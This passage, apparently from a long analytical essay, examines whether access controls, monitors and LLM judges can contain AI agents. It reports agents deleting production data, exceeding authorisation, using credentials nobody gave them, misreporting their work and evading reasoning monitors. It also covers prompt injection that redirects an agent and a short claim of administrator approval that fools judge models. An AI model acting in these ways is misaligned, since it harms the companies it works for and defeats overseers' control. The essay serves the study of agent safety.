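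After the July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the package server, and this also helped for a short time. The rebuild erased the agents' messages but left the agents able to exchange new ones, which they were doing by 8 July.

The lack of a clear success in these accounts is weak evidence of how often controls work. If a sandbox had blocked the PocketOS agent's request, Crane would have seen an error message and had no reason to write a post about it.

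### Why the incidents give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful runs divided by the total number of runs, and both numbers are unknown. Suppose agents caused 40 serious deletions last year. That would be one deletion per 25,000 runs if agents with access to production completed a million runs, or one per 25 million if they completed a billion.

The public learns about incidents largely by chance. Lemkin and Crane chose to post about their incidents. The Kiro outage became public about two months after it happened, when employees spoke to a newspaper. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. A company that restores its database quickly and has no angry customers may never mention the incident.

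Incident databases don't solve this, because they depend largely on the same news reports. The AI Incident Database collects several articles about Kiro alongside Amazon's reply, but articles that repeat one newspaper's reporting don't confirm it independently. The OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", lists significant data loss. Railway later said it had recovered everything, so adding up losses from such entries would count data that PocketOS has back.

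The incidents also can't show how much a control reduces the risk. If 80% of all agents had excessive permissions, and permissions had no effect on the risk, there would still be about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four randomly chosen incidents all involved such agents. Estimating the effect would require knowing how many agents with excessive permissions, and how many without them, never caused any harm. The individual cases are still useful because they show how the damage happened. For example, the PocketOS agent's deletion request would have failed without that access token.

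A large company could calculate its own rate of harmful actions by recording every run with production access and every harmful action, including those that a control blocked. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of serious incidents to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Such investigations would make cases easier to compare, but they wouldn't cover the runs in which nothing went wrong.

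### The cases against the controls

An agent registry would have made little difference in any of the four cases, because the people responsible already knew the agents existed. A token budget wouldn't have prevented a single deletion request. At OpenAI, however, a lower limit might have ended some runs earlier, because the agents behind most of the activity used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

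| Control | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Absent: the agent could change production during a freeze | Misconfigured: the role was too broad, and nobody had to give a second approval | Misconfigured: an access token for domains could delete data | Overcome: the agents used credentials that nobody had given them |
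| Containment | Absent: development and production weren't separate | Not reported | Absent: an agent working in staging could reach production | Overcome: the agents exploited flaws in a shared server |
| Agent registry | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| Token budget | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing | A lower limit might have ended some runs |
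| Monitoring and stopping | Not reported | Not reported | Too slow for a nine-second deletion | Alerts at OpenAI didn't stop the runs; Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| Recovery | The rollback worked | Service returned, reportedly after 13 hours | Railway recovered the data | Hugging Face revoked credentials and rebuilt servers |

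## Can controls built for staff and software hold an agent that chooses its own actions?

People who draw lessons from such incidents disagree about how much access controls can do. Some think companies are repeating old mistakes and should apply the standards they already have. Others also want each action checked against the purpose of the task. More sceptical people think no outside limit can replace a model that reliably stays within its instructions.

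### The case for existing standards

Fisher and Galluzzo, writing for NIST, say that many problems with agents are decades-old problems in identity management. Employees shared passwords with each other before they shared them with agents, and misuse of long-lived keys caused serious breaches before agents existed. Fisher and Galluzzo advise organisations to start by comparing their current practices with existing standards, because large numbers of agents will make every gap worse.

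The PocketOS deletion fits this explanation well. The access token gave control over a whole hosting account and had been left in an unrelated file, so an intruder or a faulty script could also have used it to do damage.

They concede that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential. They propose managing credentials properly across the whole enterprise, so that no forgotten ones remain. This doesn't help against unknown software flaws, like those that OpenAI's agents exploited in the package server.

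### The case for checking purpose

In Permit's *Uber Just Published the Agent Identity Blueprint*, Or Weis calls Uber's actor chains and short-lived access tokens only "the floor". An access token that expires in five minutes can still permit the wrong action before then. In his example, a user asks an agent to summarise her issues in Linear, a project-tracking tool. One issue contains planted text, and after reading it the agent sets out to "verify employee compliance" by sending user data to an outside address. The user's permissions might cover every step, even though the agent is no longer doing the task she set.

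Weis calls this "intent drift". He considers the change of task a more useful warning than the first obviously harmful call, which may come late. Under his proposal, the agent could list the user's own issues to summarise them, but would need fresh consent to list other users or export data.

AEGIS (2026), in a response to NIST's concept paper, puts the same idea as a formula. The access decision should be

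*f*(identity, action, intent context),

because an agent keeps its identity while its aims change from task to task. AEGIS presents this as a way out of the usual choice between permissions that are too broad and too narrow.

One reader of the NIST post observed that even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid, nobody may be able to tell whether the work still serves what the user approved. Another wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

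The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, planned to extend its list of identity risks to cover agents, then decided that agents needed a separate list. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* attributes the decision to three differences: anyone can copy an agent at scale, an agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and no standard process exists for issuing its credentials. Kantara also lists "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its permissions stay the same.

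Like these critics, NIST recommends detailed permissions and tokens that carry the context of a request, and most of Weis's conditions for the Linear agent would fit into those formats. The critics and NIST disagree mainly about actions that nobody listed in advance, where a person or a program has to judge whether an action still serves the task. Permit sells software for making such decisions, and AEGIS promotes its own specification.

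### The case that the model itself must stay in bounds

OpenAI treats staying within limits as something a model does well or badly. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could carry on without asking the user and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Both articles rely on a Wall Street Journal report.

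Access controls alone do not seem to have been enough for GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI chose to retrain the model rather than release it and tell customers to restrict its permissions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour the developer wants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly puts "Obeying Restrictions" in its alignment chapter, with tests of whether the model respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer.

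OpenAI also has more reason for caution than its customers because it can't set permissions inside the companies that use its models, and some will set them badly. A company with tight controls might have used GPT-6.1 Astra safely for work that needs little access.

Training a model to respect limits can conflict with making it useful. According to Digital Trends, GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. An agent persistent enough to work around a missing file can also work around a refusal, and Jain said the right balance was hard to find.

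Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

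OpenAI, which shelved a model for exceeding its scope, does not rely on training alone either. It says its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra included monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, a traditional external control.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a mathematical answer to part of the dispute. It examines which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before it breaks a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do most of the gateways and tool-call checks that companies use for agents.

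Such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, rules under which every violation shows after a finite number of steps. Write *σ* for a run, meaning a sequence of actions, and *σ*[..*i*] for its first *i* actions. Let *P* be the set of runs the rule allows. Then *P* is a safety property if

for every *σ* not in *P*, there is an *i* such that no continuation of *σ*[..*i*] is in *P*.

Nothing the program does later can put the violation right. The table applies this to several rules, some of them Schneider's.

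| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never write to this database | Yes | The first write is the violation |
| Send no messages after reading a file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether a read has happened |
| Deliver the service once a customer has paid | No | The monitor can block other actions but can't make the seller deliver |
| Let salaries have no influence on the report | No | It depends on what the report would have said if the salaries had been different |
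| Keep nobody waiting longer than 60 seconds | No | The violation shows at a definite time, but the monitor can't stop the clock |
| Act as the owner intended | Not as it stands | The same actions may be what one owner wanted and another didn't |

A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule in place of the one the organisation wants. To keep salaries out of a report, it could stop any agent that has opened the salary file from sending messages. This works but also blocks harmless messages. At the extreme, blocking every action would satisfy every rule of this kind.

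"Act as the owner intended" loses some of its meaning when administrators turn it into enforceable rules. Suppose an owner tells an agent to delete files that nobody needs, and an administrator translates this as "delete only files that nobody has opened for a year". The agent could then delete a contract last opened 14 months ago, but not yesterday's failed test results. More exceptions would help with the cases the administrator thinks of. Waiting for proof that someone needed a file doesn't help, because the proof comes when that person looks for the file and finds it deleted. A delay before deletions take effect, like the one Railway now applies, at least gives people time to object.

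Realistic rules also become complicated. The policy tested in *Tether* (2026), a system for monitoring agents, has 24 rules plus many allowlists and exemptions. Seven of the rules exist only to protect secrets. Tether lets the user describe a forbidden outcome, such as a secret leaving the company. A language model then tries to prove that the rules prevent this outcome or to find a sequence of actions that leads to it. Describing the outcome can be easier than checking 24 rules by hand, but somebody still has to think of the outcome.

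The guarantee also holds only if the monitor sees every relevant action and the program cannot alter the monitor. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and some hidden, and that the rule must cover them all. A coding agent might send data in an email, a web request, a package upload or a comment on a code change.

### Rules that need a judge

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. A program can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, but not the rule "never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list", because something has to judge whether a text contains personal data. Checking whether an action still serves the user's purpose also requires judgement.

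A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray proves that, for a single decision, the available information sets the best possible trade-off between these errors, and that no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. Additional information can improve the trade-off, which supports giving the judge more context.

One of Ray's tests supports this too. Each of 123 tool calls appeared twice with identical wording, once after an instruction from the user and once, unauthorised, after the same instruction in a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a smaller one scored 50%, no better than guessing.

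Other results were less encouraging. Ray had 23 models judge 132 instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. When the method was set to let one Gemma model miss at most 10% of attacks, the model missed 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. This is partly due to the small sample, because the method blocks more when it has fewer attacks to calibrate on. With a limit of 5%, it blocked everything for every model, and about 18 attacks are too few to certify that limit however good the judge is.

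The judge can also be deceived. Adding a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

In live runs of a small agent, the 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. These models are far weaker than the ones companies now use, so the percentages don't carry over, but the trade-off between stopping attacks and letting work through still applies, as the two passes of Anthropic's classifier showed.

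### Restraints that staff have and agents lack

Access controls have never been the only thing that stops employees from causing harm. A payroll clerk can often see more records than she needs and could do a lot of damage if nothing else held her back.

One control on an employee is her contract. Her employer can dismiss or sue her, and she knows this before she acts. An agent has no job or savings to lose. Deleting it after an incident removes that agent but doesn't deter the next one. Further training can change the model's behaviour, but usually only the developer can do that.

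The clerk also has a reputation to protect. An agent's record differs because what one copy does is evidence about every copy of the same version doing similar work. A company can test an agent on a thousand tasks before giving it any access, which is an advantage over hiring a clerk. But a new model version needs a new record, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than at work. Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated.

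People also work slowly. A clerk who deletes customer records one at a time gives her colleagues time to notice, whereas the PocketOS agent needed nine seconds. A company can slow agents down with rate limits, but it often uses agents because they are fast.

Finally, employees are separate people who make different mistakes. Zhou and Zhang note that tasks sharing one model can have different identities and permissions. An identity system may therefore list a thousand principals that all have the same model's faults.

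Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a new refund policy. If their errors are independent, about ten agents will misread it, and the number will almost never exceed 30. If the errors all come from one fault in the model, there is a 99% chance that no agent misreads the policy and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but a company can correct the refunds of ten agents much more easily than those of 1,000.

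Real copies fall between these extremes, because they have different prompts and read different material. In the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, even though they had read the same messages as the agents that did. A company can limit the risk by moving a few agents to a new model before the rest, or by using models from more than one developer, though it then has more models to test.

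In some ways, agents are also easier to control than employees. A company can record everything an agent does at work, pause it at any moment and restrict it to three tools, conditions that few employees would accept.

### When the checker is the same model

Companies often require one person to request a payment and another to approve it, a control called separation of duties. Fraud then takes two dishonest people, and an honest mistake has to get past both. A company could do the same with two agents, each with its own identity and permissions. This would formally satisfy the rule even if both agents used the same model.

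How much the second agent adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers can each block an action, and they miss shares *β*₁ and *β*₂ of harmful actions. Ray points out that the share both miss can lie anywhere between

max(0, *β*₁ + *β*₂ − 1) and min(*β*₁, *β*₂).

If two checkers each miss 10% of problems, the share that both miss may be anywhere from zero to 10%. If their errors were independent, it would be 1%. For two copies of one model with the same instructions and material, it is likely to be nearer 10%, so the second copy would add cost but little protection.

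A check by the same model may still have some value. Reviewing one payment is a narrower task than running the accounts, and a copy that starts without the first agent's long history may notice what the first overlooked. A company can measure how well the check works by collecting harmful actions its agents have proposed and counting how many the reviewer lets through. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands doesn't answer this question, because the researchers chose the commands instead of using mistakes the agent had made by itself.

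The checks are more independent if the reviewer sees different information from the first agent. If the reviewer looks up the supplier's bank details in the company's own records, a false account number on the invoice won't mislead it. A fixed limit on the amount is more independent still, because it involves no model. A human approver doesn't share the model's faults but has others, like those of the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands.

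### More capable agents under the same permissions

When a company upgrades a model, the agent's permissions usually stay the same, but the agent may be able to do more with them. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to edit any file in a repository but can't reach the production database. One of the files is a script that the deployment system runs with production access. A weak agent may never notice that the script gives it a way to change the database, but a stronger one that needs a change there could edit the script so that the deployment system makes it.

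The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a direct violation was blocked. It concludes that no current system reliably connects the safety of single actions with the safety of a whole task.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that agents can become more likely to take unauthorised actions as models improve. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs of simulated cybersecurity tasks. Such an attack tampers with software that others install. The figure was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the still earlier GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but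 went ahead because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests, it attacked targets even after being told that anything not listed was off limits.

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The rates also count completed attacks, so the increase may come from greater skill, greater willingness or both. Whatever the cause, a company that keeps the same permissions will have more harmful runs.

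OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a contrasting result from an evaluation in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The two organisations set different tasks, so both results can be right. Together they show that a model's tendency to stay in scope depends heavily on the situation, and a company shouldn't assume that its own agents will always stay in scope because a model did so in its developer's test.

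### Why narrow permissions help whatever the model intends

A database rejects a deletion from a read-only account whether the agent using it is confused, manipulated or deceptive, and the administrator doesn't have to find out which. This is the strongest argument against relying on the model itself. Schneider's theory supports it, because removing some of a program's possible actions never causes the program to break an enforceable rule.

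Good behaviour in the past gives much weaker assurance than removing a permission. If an agent with permission to delete records has done no harm in 10,000 independent runs, its rate of harmful runs could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level, or 300 in a million. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that evaluations count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as those that occurred. Removing the permission immediately reduces the number of possible effects, and the reduction lasts when the company changes models.

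Blocking individual calls is less dependable than removing a permission, because a refusal can change what the agent tries next. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without the strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more lenient judge the numbers were 29 and 22, a difference that could be due to chance. The attacks that succeeded only with a judge did so because the judge failed to recognise them. An agent whose account has no permission to send email cannot send one through that account, however it rewords the request.

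Permissions can't be narrower than the job requires. A payroll agent has to be able to pay every employee, so it can also pay one of them twice or underpay all of them. The company can cap each payment and have someone review unusual amounts. An underpayment of 2% would pass both checks, and whether the agent makes that mistake depends on the model.
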